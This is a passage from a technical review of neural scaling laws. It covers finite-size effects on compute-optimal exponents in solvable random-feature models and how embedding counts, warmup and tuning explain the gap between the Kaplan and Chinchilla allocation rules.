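The capacity term, which depends only on d, corresponds to the Chinchilla formula's size penalty, and the aligned-feature term, which depends only on r, corresponds to its data penalty. Only these two terms matter in Phase Ia. The size penalty has exponent 2α+2β−1, the data penalty has exponent (2α+2β−1)/(2α), and the usual calculation gives the correct ξ of 1/(2α+1).

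The two-term form fails in every other phase. In Phases Ib and Ic, the same two terms control the loss, but the learning rate depends on d, so the aligned-feature term also depends on d. The formula omits the cross-term in Phases II and III, and the gradient-noise term in Phases III and IV.

Dropping the other terms can cause a large error. At (0.7, 1.2), keeping only r^(−2) and d^(−1.4) gives ξ = 0.588 and η = 0.824. With these exponents, ten times the compute would cut the loss to 15 percent of its previous value, compared with 23 percent in the full model. A fit to simulated runs would probably not have exactly this error, because the two fitted exponents would partly account for the missing terms, making them effective exponents that are valid over the fitting window.

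This does not prove that language models have the same kind of cross-term. The interaction between model size and data that Videau and colleagues found could have a cause other than distorted features.

### Other solvable linear models

Several groups have solved close relatives of this model, and the differences help to show where each term comes from.

Bordelon and colleagues analysed gradient descent on both limited datasets and fresh data. When noise is negligible and the target is not too easy, their compute-optimal exponents match those of Phase Ia. They also found that early in training, the loss approaches its infinite-size value as 1/N for every task. Late in training, the exponent depends on the task, and in one of their examples it is 0.5. Stopping runs early could therefore give a model-size exponent twice as large as the final one.

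Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, studied why fitted scaling laws show no variance error that grows with model size, although statistical theory usually includes one. They proved that with M parameters, N examples and noisy labels, the variance error is roughly the smaller of M and N^(1/(2α)), divided by N. For harder targets, this error falls faster than the others and so disappears from the leading behaviour. Their main bounds cover the conditions of Phase Ia and hold for every finite M and N, up to constant factors. In one simulation, a two-term fit gave exponents of 0.54 and 0.34, close to the theoretical 0.50 and 0.33.

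But label noise can change the exponents. When β is between 0 and 1/2, Lin and colleagues find that the best learning rate shrinks as the budget grows, and ξ becomes 1/(2α+2β+1). At α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, ξ is 0.33, compared with 0.42 for Phase Ia without label noise. Paquette and colleagues expect their exponents to hold under noisy labels only up to the scale where the noise becomes the limiting factor.

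*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) studies ridge regression, which fits all the examples at once with a penalty on large weights. The cross-term still appears, even though ridge regression has no training steps or gradient noise. Paquette and colleagues compare ridge regression with SGD in Phase III. The distorted-feature and capacity terms are the same for both, but SGD's noise term is r^(−(2−1/(2α))), while ridge regression has r^(−2), which decays faster. The distortion therefore comes from the random features, and the slower term comes from SGD.

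*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a variant without random mixing, in which the model keeps the N largest features. Because this variant does not scatter the leading features, it has no cross-term.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The random matrix W makes F and K random. To remove the randomness, Paquette and colleagues replace the part that depends on W with the solution of a deterministic equation, a standard technique in random matrix theory. Their proofs apply to this deterministic version. They conjecture that the ratio of its loss to the true expected loss approaches 1 as d grows, and the curves match closely in simulations with d from 200 to 12,800. Proving the conjecture would require more precise estimates than existing theorems provide. Defilippis and colleagues prove such an approximation for ridge regression, with a relative error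 that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of features and examples, but their result does not cover SGD.

The main theorem also requires α > 1/4 and β < 1 + 2α, and it excludes the phase boundaries, where logarithms can appear. The point (0.7, 1.2) meets these conditions. The exponents for Phase Ic are conjectural even for the deterministic version, because that phase does not meet them. The theorem describes an average over training runs. When 2α > 1, the loss curve of a single run does not approach a deterministic curve, even in a very large model.

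The exponents also depend on assuming a linear model, squared loss, normally distributed features, a constant learning rate and an unlimited supply of fresh data. Language models violate the first two assumptions, and their developers rarely use plain SGD. In Phases III and IV, SGD's noise helps determine the exponents, so a different optimiser could change them. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) analyses an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient component, and finds that it changes the noise enough to affect the scaling law. The same paper shows that the power law also depends on the data. An earlier analysis of that optimiser assumed that the feature variances stay above a minimum, and found that the loss approached its limit exponentially instead.

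There is some evidence that real networks have power-law features. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found power-law spectra in the internal activations of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Bordelon and colleagues measured how quickly an image-recognition network's features and target decayed at the start of training, and used this to predict a loss exponent of 0.05. A linearised version of the network, whose features cannot change, followed the prediction closely, but networks that learned new features during training had substantially different exponents.

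## How large must the model be before the predicted exponents appear?

For power-law random features, Paquette and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that d above 1,000 seems to be enough in every phase if an error of ±0.05 in the exponents is acceptable, though they call the truth "somewhat complicated". Their measurements support the rule for the loss exponent η, but estimates of the parameter-count exponent ξ are often off by more than 0.05, and near some phase boundaries ξ may not settle until d is in the millions or beyond.

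### Thirteen model sizes and 32 problems

Paquette and colleagues trained models of 13 sizes with SGD, from d = 200 to d = 12,800, each 1.33 or 1.5 times the size of the last. They did this for 32 pairs of α and β and estimated the exponents with two of the methods Hoffmann and colleagues had used for language models.

Both methods start from a series of compute budgets. In the first, the researcher finds which of the 13 models has the lowest loss at each budget. A power law fitted to those losses gives η, and a power law fitted to the sizes of the models that achieved them gives ξ. The second method estimates ξ from IsoFLOP curves. At each budget, the researcher fits a parabola to log loss against log model size and takes the bottom of the parabola as the best size. That size can fall between the sizes of two of the 13 models.

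The table gives the results for two pairs.

| (α, β) | Exponent | Method | Measured | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.7) | η | Lowest losses | 0.648 | 0.643 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | ξ | Winning sizes | 0.508 | 0.5 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | ξ | Parabolas | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | η | Lowest losses | 0.515 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | ξ | Winning sizes | 0.551 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | ξ | Parabolas | 0.565 | 0.5 |

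Both pairs lie on phase boundaries, which the main theorem excludes. At (0.7, 0.7), this makes agreement easier because the aligned-feature and gradient-noise terms have the same exponent, so the slope does not change when one replaces the other as the larger term.

At (0.5, 0.7) the two exponents differ, and all three estimates are too high. The aligned-feature term probably explains some of this. If it were still larger than the noise term, both ξ and η would be 0.583. The measurements fall between that value and 0.5. Logarithmic corrections, which can appear on phase boundaries, may also contribute.

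The other pairs show the same pattern. Paquette and colleagues compared theory and measurement along three lines through the (α, β) plane, which together cross every phase. The loss exponents agreed well with theory, but the parameter-count exponents agreed less well, and the two methods of estimating them sometimes gave different values.

One reason is that they used the same range of budgets, 10^6 to 5 × 10^8 operations, for every pair, a choice they describe as clearly suboptimal. At the top of that range, the power law fitted to the best-performing sizes for (0.5, 0.7) gives an optimal size of about 15,500. The experiment included no model that large, so it could not find the true optimum at the highest budgets.

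### The exponent depends on the fitting window

For (0.5, 0.7), budgets from 10^6 to 10^8 give ξ = 0.51. Narrowing the range to 2 × 10^6 to 5 × 10^7, with the same training runs, raises ξ to 0.58.

The coarse grid of sizes probably accounts for much of this jump. Compute rises 25-fold across the narrower window, so if ξ is 0.5, the best size rises only fivefold and covers about five of the 13 sizes. Choosing the neighbouring size at one end of the window would change the slope between the two ends by about 0.11.

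To separate real drift from such accidents, Paquette and colleagues turned to the deterministic equation for the expected loss. Its solutions contain no sampling noise, and solving it for many closely spaced sizes is cheap. They used sizes 5 percent apart and 100 budgets between 2 × 10^4 and 2 × 10^7, then slid a window of 20 budgets from the low end to the high end. For one choice of α and β, the results were:

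| Budgets used in the fit | η | ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20 | 0.440 | 0.450 |
| Highest 20 | 0.413 | 0.575 |
| All 100 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The fit to all 100 budgets averages over a slope that rises by 0.125 within three decades of compute, so its parameter-count exponent of close to one half does not confirm the Chinchilla rule. The loss exponent changes by only 0.027 over the same range.

The deterministic equation also allows a more direct measurement of the local exponent. The compute-optimal frontier touches the loss curve of each model size at the budget for which that size is best. So for two neighbouring sizes, d1 and d2, Paquette and colleagues look for the one straight line that is tangent to both loss curves. If it touches them at budgets f1 and f2, then

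local ξ ≈ log(d2/d1) / log(f2/f1)

For example, if d rises from 1,000 to 1,050 while the budget at the point of contact rises by 10 percent, the local exponent is 0.51. The method needs no fitting window, but it is often impractical for real training runs because noise in the loss curves would shift the points of contact.

With this method, the local exponents at (0.7, 1.2) were still changing at the largest sizes reached with one A100-day of compute. Paquette and colleagues saw this drift in the SGD runs, in the deterministic equation and in the four-term formula for the loss. The last two contain no randomness, so sampling noise cannot be the cause. The four-term formula also predicted the size of the deviations from the asymptotic exponents and how they would change with d, so the theory accounts for the drift as a finite-size effect.

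### The burn-in before gradient noise dominates

Part of the drift at (0.7, 1.2) comes from what Paquette and colleagues call a burn-in, the initial period before gradient noise overtakes the aligned-feature term. The burn-in shifts the measured exponents towards ξ = 0.632 and η = 0.737, away from the asymptotic 0.5 and 0.643.

Their formulas include constant factors for both terms, so we can estimate how long the burn-in lasts. The ratio of the aligned-feature term to the noise term falls as r^(−0.714). With a learning rate of 0.2, less than half the stability limit, the two terms are equal after about 28 steps.

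The aligned-feature term still affects the slope long after that. If σ is the local exponent with which the sum of the two terms falls as r grows, then balancing that sum against the distorted-feature term gives

ξ = (σ − 0.286)/(σ + 0.714) and η = σ/(σ + 0.714)

The table shows how these values approach their limits. It omits the capacity term, and its constants are approximate because the theorem gives the terms only up to constant factors.

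| Steps r | Aligned features ÷ noise | σ | ξ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.576 | 0.697 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 1.43 | 0.533 | 0.666 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.34 | 0.512 | 0.652 |
| 12,800 | 0.01 | 1.29 | 0.502 | 0.644 |
| Limit | 0 | 1.286 | 0.5 | 0.643 |

At the optimum, the number of steps is proportional to d, so larger models train further past the burn-in. By 1,000 steps, the remaining error in both exponents is about 0.01, well within the rule of thumb's ±0.05.

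Other pairs in Phase III take longer to settle. The ratio of the two terms falls as r to the power −(β/α − 1), which is very slow when β is only slightly larger than α, but the possible error is also smaller in that case. At (α, β) = (0.7, 0.8), the early balance would give ξ = 0.533 and η = 0.667, so neither exponent can be far off even if the burn-in is very long.

### Why ξ is harder to measure than η

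Even without any drift, ξ is harder to measure because the loss barely changes near the best model size. At (0.7, 1.2), a model 25 percent larger than the optimum, trained with the same compute, has a loss only about 2 percent higher. For small changes, the two terms that meet at the optimum, which scale as d^1.286 and d^(−0.714) at fixed compute, give a fractional increase in loss of about

½ × 1.286 × 0.714 × (ln(d/d*))²

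where d* is the best size. The square makes small errors in size almost invisible in the loss. It also means that a small error in the loss can hide a large error in size: a 1 percent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 15 percent in d.

Suppose a researcher measures the frontier over a factor of 100 in compute, and the measured loss is 1 percent too high at one end and 1 percent too low at the other. The loss exponent η then changes by about 0.004. If the same 1 percent errors shift the apparent best model size by 15 percent in opposite directions at the two ends, the size exponent ξ changes by about 0.06. That is roughly 15 times the error in η and exceeds the tolerance in the rule of thumb.

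Fitting parabolas helps by using all the model sizes at a given budget, but it introduces a different error. A parabola is symmetric, while the loss rises more steeply for models that are too large than for models that are too small. The fitted minimum therefore depends on how many sizes the researcher includes on each side.

### Slow relaxation near phase boundaries

Paquette and colleagues found that the exponents can converge to their asymptotic values extremely slowly near a phase boundary, where two terms of the loss can fall at almost the same rate.

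In Phase III, the capacity term causes this as α approaches 1/2. When r = d, the noise and distorted-feature terms are both about d^(−(2−1/(2α))), and the capacity term is d^(−2α). The capacity term therefore shrinks relative to the other two as d^(−g), where

g = (2α − 1)²/(2α)

The next table gives its size relative to the noise term, with every constant factor set to 1.

| α | g | d = 10^3 | d = 10^6 |
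|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.114 | 45% | 21% |
| 0.55 | 0.009 | 94% | 88% |

The capacity term is still large at α = 0.7, but it causes only small errors in the exponents. Minimising the sum of all four terms at (0.7, 1.2), again with constants of 1, gives ξ = 0.490 and η = 0.654 at d = 1,000. The errors are small because the asymptotic value of ξ is one half on both sides of this boundary and that of η is continuous across it.

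The boundary between Phases IVa and IVb, at α ≈ 0.293, causes more trouble because ξ jumps there. At a fixed budget, the capacity term makes the loss high for small models, and the aligned-feature term makes it high for large ones. Gradient noise is the largest term for a range of sizes in between.

Exactly at the boundary, the noise term does not depend on model size, so a range of sizes gives about the same loss. For β = 0.7, this range runs from d = f^0.5 to d = f^0.58. On either side of the boundary, the loss changes slightly across the range, and the theoretical best size is at the end with the lower loss.

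The tilt can be too slight for any experiment to detect. At α = 0.30 and β = 0.7, just inside Phase IVa, the losses at the two ends differ by a factor of f^0.006. If the constants are 1, the loss at one end would be half the loss at the other only at about 10^51 operations.

In Phase IVb, the valley floor is lower at the larger-model end. At α = 0.27 and β = 0.7, the floor runs from f^0.5 to f^0.572. These ends differ by a factor of ten only once the budget reaches about 10^14 operations, when the best model has about 10^8 parameters. At smaller budgets, the valley's rounded edges cover most of the floor, so the measured best size may not follow either power law. This is consistent with Paquette and colleagues' report that theoretical and measured exponents in this phase agree quantitatively only when d is larger than they could simulate.

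That finding seems to contradict their statement that d above 1,000 suffices in all phases. The example at α = 0.27 suggests how both could be true. If an experiment found the wrong end of the floor, it would give η = 0.270 instead of 0.288, an error of less than 0.02, and ξ = 0.5 instead of 0.572, an error of 0.07. The rule is therefore safest when applied to the loss exponent η, because near this boundary an accurate η is no evidence that ξ has settled.

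### Momentum and sign-based optimisers

Later studies of the same model changed the optimiser. Ferbach, Everett and colleagues studied momentum in *Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025). Momentum moves the weights along a running average of past gradients instead of only the latest one. They proved that momentum with fixed settings has the same scaling exponents as plain SGD. Their alternative, dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration (DANA), changes the momentum settings with model size or training time and improves the exponents for much of the region where 2α > 1.

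One version, DANA-constant, has its own burn-in. Its momentum term needs a learning rate proportional to 1/d to remain stable, so momentum takes about d steps to have any visible effect. Until then, the loss follows the same scaling law as SGD. This burn-in grows in proportion to model size, unlike the one in Phase III, which has a fixed length. If every run in a comparison stopped before d steps, DANA-constant would appear to have no advantage over SGD, however many model sizes the researcher tested.

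A second version, DANA-decaying, avoids this delay by replacing d with the number of feature directions that training has reached so far. When 2α > 1, its best model size never grows as the square root of compute, so the one-half exponent depends on the optimiser as well as on the data.

Ferbach and colleagues tested 84 pairs of α and β, again with 13 sizes up to d = 12,800. The loss curves from training matched their equations almost exactly, but the exponents fitted to the frontier matched only approximately. In the examples they plot, η was within 0.09 of theory and ξ within 0.13. These errors are larger than ±0.05, so the rule of thumb for SGD does not hold for this wider set of optimisers.

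The loss curves match closely, so the main problem is more likely to be the finite range of sizes or the fitting method than the equations. Ferbach and colleagues also solved the equations, without simulating training, for sizes up to about 3.3 million, and report that the loss exponents at those sizes matched their predictions.

SignSGD keeps only the signs of the gradients, and theorists often study it as a simpler substitute for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* derives four loss terms that correspond to those of SGD. The terms for aligned and distorted features fall faster with training than under SGD. At α = 0.7, the exponent of the number of steps in the distorted-feature term is 0.333 under signSGD, compared with 0.286 under SGD.

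With a constant learning rate, the noise term does not fall during training. When 2α > 1, it is proportional to the model size and to the square of the learning rate. If every model used the same learning rate, larger models would eventually do worse. The predicted exponents appear only if the learning rate shrinks as a suitable power of model size.

As predicted, signSGD's compute-optimal frontier is steeper than SGD's in the signSGD study's simulations for some values of α and β, and lowering the learning rate near the end of training can make it steeper still. This is a weaker test than the numerical comparisons for SGD and momentum, because a steeper line can confirm the ranking of two optimisers without confirming either exponent to within 0.05.

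Small models can give accurate exponents when the experiment is simpler. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* kept model size fixed at 500 and measured how the loss fell with longer training. For two different problems, the fitted exponents matched the theoretical values of 1/3 and 5/9 with the best constant learning rate, and 1/2 and 5/7 with the best schedule.

This experiment avoids two of the main difficulties. It does not require finding the best model size, and the loss that a model of size 500 can never remove is known exactly, so it can be subtracted. A good result at d = 500 therefore does not imply that the compute-optimal exponents would be equally accurate.

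### Why 1,000 is not a threshold for language models

The rule of thumb cannot give a minimum size for language models, because a language model learns its features instead of only weighting fixed ones, and its parameters are spread over many layers. Even the small language models in most scaling studies have far more than 1,000 parameters, so applying the rule literally would imply that their exponents have already settled at those sizes.

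The threshold also depends on the constants. The burn-in at (0.7, 1.2) is short because the two competing terms have similar coefficients and clearly different exponents. If the aligned-feature term were 100 times larger, the burn-in would last about 630 times as long, with the same asymptotic exponents. The random-features model does not determine the corresponding coefficients for a transformer.

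A tolerance of ±0.05 is also less useful for small exponents. It is a tenth of an exponent of 0.5, but as large as the compute exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models. Small exponents can be difficult to fit in simple models too. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted power laws to models with at least 200 parameters. For plain gradient descent, R² fell from 0.985 to 0.251 as the data's spectrum changed and the exponent approached zero. The paper attributes this to finite-size corrections, which bend the curve. But a nearly flat line tends to have a low R² anyway, because there is little variation for the fit to explain, so the low R² alone does not show how large the corrections are.

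To estimate the threshold for language models from theory, researchers would need at least the values of α and β, which they do not yet know how to define for real training. Ferbach and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, and found that DANA worked best with a setting that would correspond to α ≈ 0.71 in the random-features model. They caution that the meaning of α is unclear for such networks and leave open how to measure it and whether 2α > 1 in practice.

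## Why did small language models give the wrong rule for dividing compute?

Kaplan and colleagues derived their rule, that the best model size grows as C^0.73, mostly from small models. They left out part of each model when calculating its size and compute, and they trained the small models with settings that suited larger ones. Two studies from 2024 explain how these choices raised the exponent above the 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. The two studies agree on much of the cause but differ on how much each choice contributed.

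### Two rules that agree near 10^20 FLOP

With an exponent of 0.73, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. With an exponent of 0.50, the developer should use 3.2 times as many of each. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", and developers followed this conclusion in building their models. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Each of these models had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Hoffmann rule.

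Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two rules at 10^21 FLOP, where Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a best size of 4.68 billion parameters and their own gives 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached the lower loss. If we extend both power laws from these two sizes, they cross near 10^20 FLOP. At Gopher's compute budget, the older rule gives about 480 billion parameters, roughly seven times the newer rule's 70 billion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, expresses the inefficiency of such a misallocation as a multiple of compute.

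Kaplan and colleagues knew that their rule could not hold indefinitely. By their fits, the data needed to avoid overfitting grows as C^0.54, but under their rule data grows only as C^0.26. They estimated that their laws would break down by about 10^12 parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That is only 1.5 times the compute used to train Gopher. They also warned that it was hard to know when to trust their laws without a systematic understanding of the corrections to them.

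### How leaving out embeddings bends the rule

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from both model size and compute because this put models of different depths on a single trend, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) worked out how this difference affects the parameter-count exponent.

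They began by relating the two counts. Suppose a model's width, the length of each embedding, stays proportional to its number of layers. Each layer has a number of parameters proportional to the width squared, so all the layers together grow as the width cubed. The embeddings grow only in proportion to the width, and therefore as the cube root of the rest. If N counts the non-embedding parameters, the total is

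N_T = N + ω·N^(1/3)

Pearce and Song fitted ω to the list of models in the Chinchilla study and got 47,491. When they fitted the power instead of fixing it, they got 0.34, close to the expected one third.

Next they put this total into the Chinchilla formula, but measured compute as Kaplan and colleagues did, with C = 6ND and no embeddings:

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B·(6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the compute at which a model of size N is the best choice:

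C = 6N · [(βB/αA) · (N + ωN^(1/3))^(1+α) / (N + ωN^(1/3)/3)]^(1/β)

This approaches a power law for very large and very small models, but is not one in between. In very large models the ω terms become negligible, and N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), the usual result. In very small models almost all parameters are embeddings, so N_T is about ωN^(1/3) and the size penalty falls as N^(−α/3), which makes the exponent β/(α/3+β). With the Epoch AI constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponent approaches 0.51 in the large-model limit and 0.76 in the small-model limit.

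Between the limits, the local exponent rises before it falls. The table gives values calculated from Pearce and Song's formula with the same constants.

| Non-embedding parameters | Total parameters | Embedding share | Local exponent ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1.0 million | 99% | 0.78 |
| 10^6 | 5.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 2 × 10^6 | 8.0 million | 75% | 0.98 |
| 10^7 | 20 million | 51% | 0.85 |
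| 10^8 | 122 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 10^9 | 1.05 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10^10 | 10.1 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

The bump occurs because the same percentage increase in non-embedding parameters adds a larger percentage to total parameters as models grow. Adding 1 percent more non-embedding parameters increases the total by only a third of a percent in a tiny model, but by nearly 1 percent in a large one. While this percentage is rising, the rise offsets the usual diminishing returns to size, so nearly all additional compute should go into a larger model. Pearce and Song place the transition near 10 million non-embedding parameters, where embeddings make up half of the model. The bump peaks at about 2 million non-embedding parameters, or 8 million in total.

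The local exponent approaches its limit slowly, coming within 0.01 of the asymptotic value only at about 3.5 billion non-embedding parameters, more than twice the size of the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' study. The position of the bump also depends on the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 32,000, and also learned embeddings for positions in the text. With that setup, embeddings make up half of the total parameters in a model with about 21 million non-embedding parameters.

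### Simulated and real training runs

Pearce and Song used the formula to generate artificial loss curves for 20 model sizes, from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, the range that Kaplan and colleagues covered. A power law fitted to the best models had an exponent of 0.78 with the Epoch AI constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original ones. A researcher who measured models in this range would therefore find roughly Kaplan and colleagues' exponent even if Hoffmann and colleagues' law were true.

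But it also extends that law to models far smaller than the ones used to fit it. The smallest simulated model has about 440,000 parameters in total, a hundredth as many as the smallest model in the Chinchilla list.

Pearce and Song's own training runs partly fill this gap. They trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters on a collection of books, choosing the best of four learning rates for each size. The runs gave an exponent of 0.74 with embeddings excluded and 0.49 with them included. These exponents probably match the published values so closely partly by luck, because the five models span less than a factor of six in size and had a context length of only 16 tokens. The difference of 0.25 between the two exponents is harder to attribute to luck.

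The study also applies the method to the relation between loss and compute, where the missing loss floor matters too.

### From 0.88 to 0.50 in stages

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result experimentally, then removed its flaws one at a time. They used 16 models with 5 to 901 million parameters and ran the experiment on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

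They started from 0.88 because the published 0.73 is already corrected for batch size. Kaplan and colleagues had trained most models on batches of about 524,000 tokens per step, which wastes compute when the model is small. They measured an exponent of 0.88 directly, then obtained 0.73 by estimating how much compute smaller batches would have needed.

| Set-up | ξ, RefinedWeb | ξ, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
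|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

A model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left out this layer's compute, along with the embeddings. In Porian and colleagues' smallest model, the omission reduces the parameter count from 5.2 million to 0.33 million, so 6ND understates training compute about sixteenfold. In their largest model, the count falls by only 8 percent. Counting the layer corrects this uneven error and lowers the exponent to about 0.70.

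Training usually begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. A model with 5 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would finish training only 6 percent of the way through its warmup. At small budgets, the best choice was therefore an even smaller model, trained long enough to complete the warmup. As compute increased, the warmup became less of a constraint and the best model size grew quickly, which made the exponent too large. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, and the exponent fell to 0.60.

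With batches of 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues searched for better optimiser settings in 642 runs on models of six sizes, then fitted power laws to choose the batch size and learning rate for the other sizes. The smallest model got batches of about 41,000 tokens and the largest about 1.3 million. They also changed how long the optimiser averages past squared gradients, which matters when batches are small. With these settings, the exponent was 0.497 on RefinedWeb and 0.518 on OpenWebText2, and the predicted model size at Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's size.

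As in the random-features model, the flat loss curve near the best model size magnified these errors. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each improved the loss by up to 0.5 nats at low budgets but made little difference at high budgets. Errors this uneven can easily shift the apparent best size at low budgets.

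### Learning-rate decay was not the main cause

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed the wrong rule to Kaplan and colleagues' learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it over about 130 billion tokens, even when the run they were evaluating was much shorter. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look worse than they should, and so made additional data seem less valuable than additional parameters.

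Porian and colleagues tested Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation by giving each run its own learning-rate schedule. They had already made two other corrections, and this change lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Their final result of about 0.50 uses no decay. In Pearce and Song's small runs, moving from one schedule per model size to six raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, the opposite of what Hoffmann and colleagues expected. Decay improves the loss, but it does not necessarily change the best division of compute.

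Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation based on model size is better supported. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan and colleagues' had fewer than 100 million, a size at which the counting error is large.

### How much did the count contribute?

The two explanations describe nearly the same correction in different words. Pearce and Song count the embeddings as part of the model, while Porian and colleagues count the last layer. Each of these is a single table with one row per vocabulary token. Porian and colleagues leave out the input embeddings because looking up a row takes almost no compute.

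Both studies also find that small models need a suitable learning rate. When Pearce and Song used a single learning rate for all model sizes, their exponent with embeddings included was 0.58 instead of 0.49.

Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much of the gap the count explains. Pearce and Song attribute all of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50 to it. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the count lowers the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, and that shortening the warmup lowers it by another 0.10. With a tuned optimiser, they needed both the old count and the long warmup to get 0.717, close to the published 0.73, whereas Pearce and Song reproduced the published figure with the old count alone.

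The contributions may not simply add up. If we apply Pearce and Song's formula to the vocabulary and best model sizes in Porian and colleagues' tuned runs, the count alone gives an exponent of roughly 0.76. Either the long warmup adds little once the optimiser is tuned, or the formula overestimates the effect of the count. Applying the old count to tuned runs with a short warmup would help decide between these explanations, but Porian and colleagues' main results do not include that combination.

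Later experiments support a large role for the way parameters are counted, but they don't settle its exact share. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, studied networks whose units communicate through on-off spikes. They set the learning rate according to model width and fitted the same runs with three parameter counts. The exponent was 0.75 when they counted neither vocabulary table, 0.62 with the output table and 0.56 with both. The drop from including the output table is close to what Porian and colleagues found. The fits use only four compute budgets, and leaving out one budget at a time moved the last exponent between 0.53 and 0.62.

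*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) also reproduced the discrepancy in two-layer transformers by counting parameters with and without embeddings. Lourie and colleagues, however, found that the choice of count matters little compared with tuning. The 2024 studies suggest that this choice explains between half and all of the gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50.

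### Finite-size effect or measurement error?

All three flaws matter less as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup takes up less of training, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimiser's settings. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that scale alone might have fixed each flaw. If Kaplan and colleagues had kept their procedure and trained much larger models, their fitted exponent would probably have fallen towards 0.5. They could not have determined from their data alone whether the networks or the procedure caused the change.

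Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count produces a finite-size effect, but the effect depends on which variables are plotted. In Pearce and Song's analysis, the exponent is 0.51 at every size if N and C include embeddings, so the way the network learns need not change near 10 million parameters. In the random-features model, by contrast, the drift during burn-in comes from the training process itself.

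Researchers can define model size as they like, but the last layer uses compute, so a compute budget that omits it is too low. Which measure of size gives the straightest line is an empirical question. Kaplan and colleagues had a reason to exclude embeddings when they compared models trained nearly to convergence. Pearce and Song assume that the Chinchilla formula holds for total parameters even in tiny models.

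The warmup and optimiser problems are errors of procedure, because better settings fix them without larger models. Porian and colleagues obtained an exponent of about 0.50 at roughly the scale of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Their search for settings and their final set of runs on one dataset together used about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute.

None of this explains the bend that Hoffmann and colleagues saw in their own best model sizes. They counted embeddings in both parameters and compute, and most of their models were large enough that counting them made little difference. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 paper, recalculated the sizes of their models in three ways and found a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The bend implies that the exponent falls further at high budgets,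 so even a C^0.50 rule may give models that are too large. The bend is a better candidate for a true finite-size effect than the original disagreement. However, Hoffmann and colleagues took many of their training settings from earlier work and rules of thumb, so poorly tuned small models could also have contributed to it.

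## Does the loss of language models follow a single exponent?

A language model's excess loss, meaning its loss above a floor, might follow a single exponent. The total loss cannot do so indefinitely, because it levels off at that floor. One exponent plus a floor describes most published loss curves well. The main evidence for a second exponent comes from a 2026 study of optimisers and depends heavily on the value of the floor.

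### How a floor turns 0.18 into 0.05

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 and the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 can describe the same curve. On the Chinchilla frontier, the local exponent of the total loss falls to 0.050 near 10^20 FLOP, where the excess loss is 28 percent of the total. Kaplan and colleagues used compute budgets of up to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

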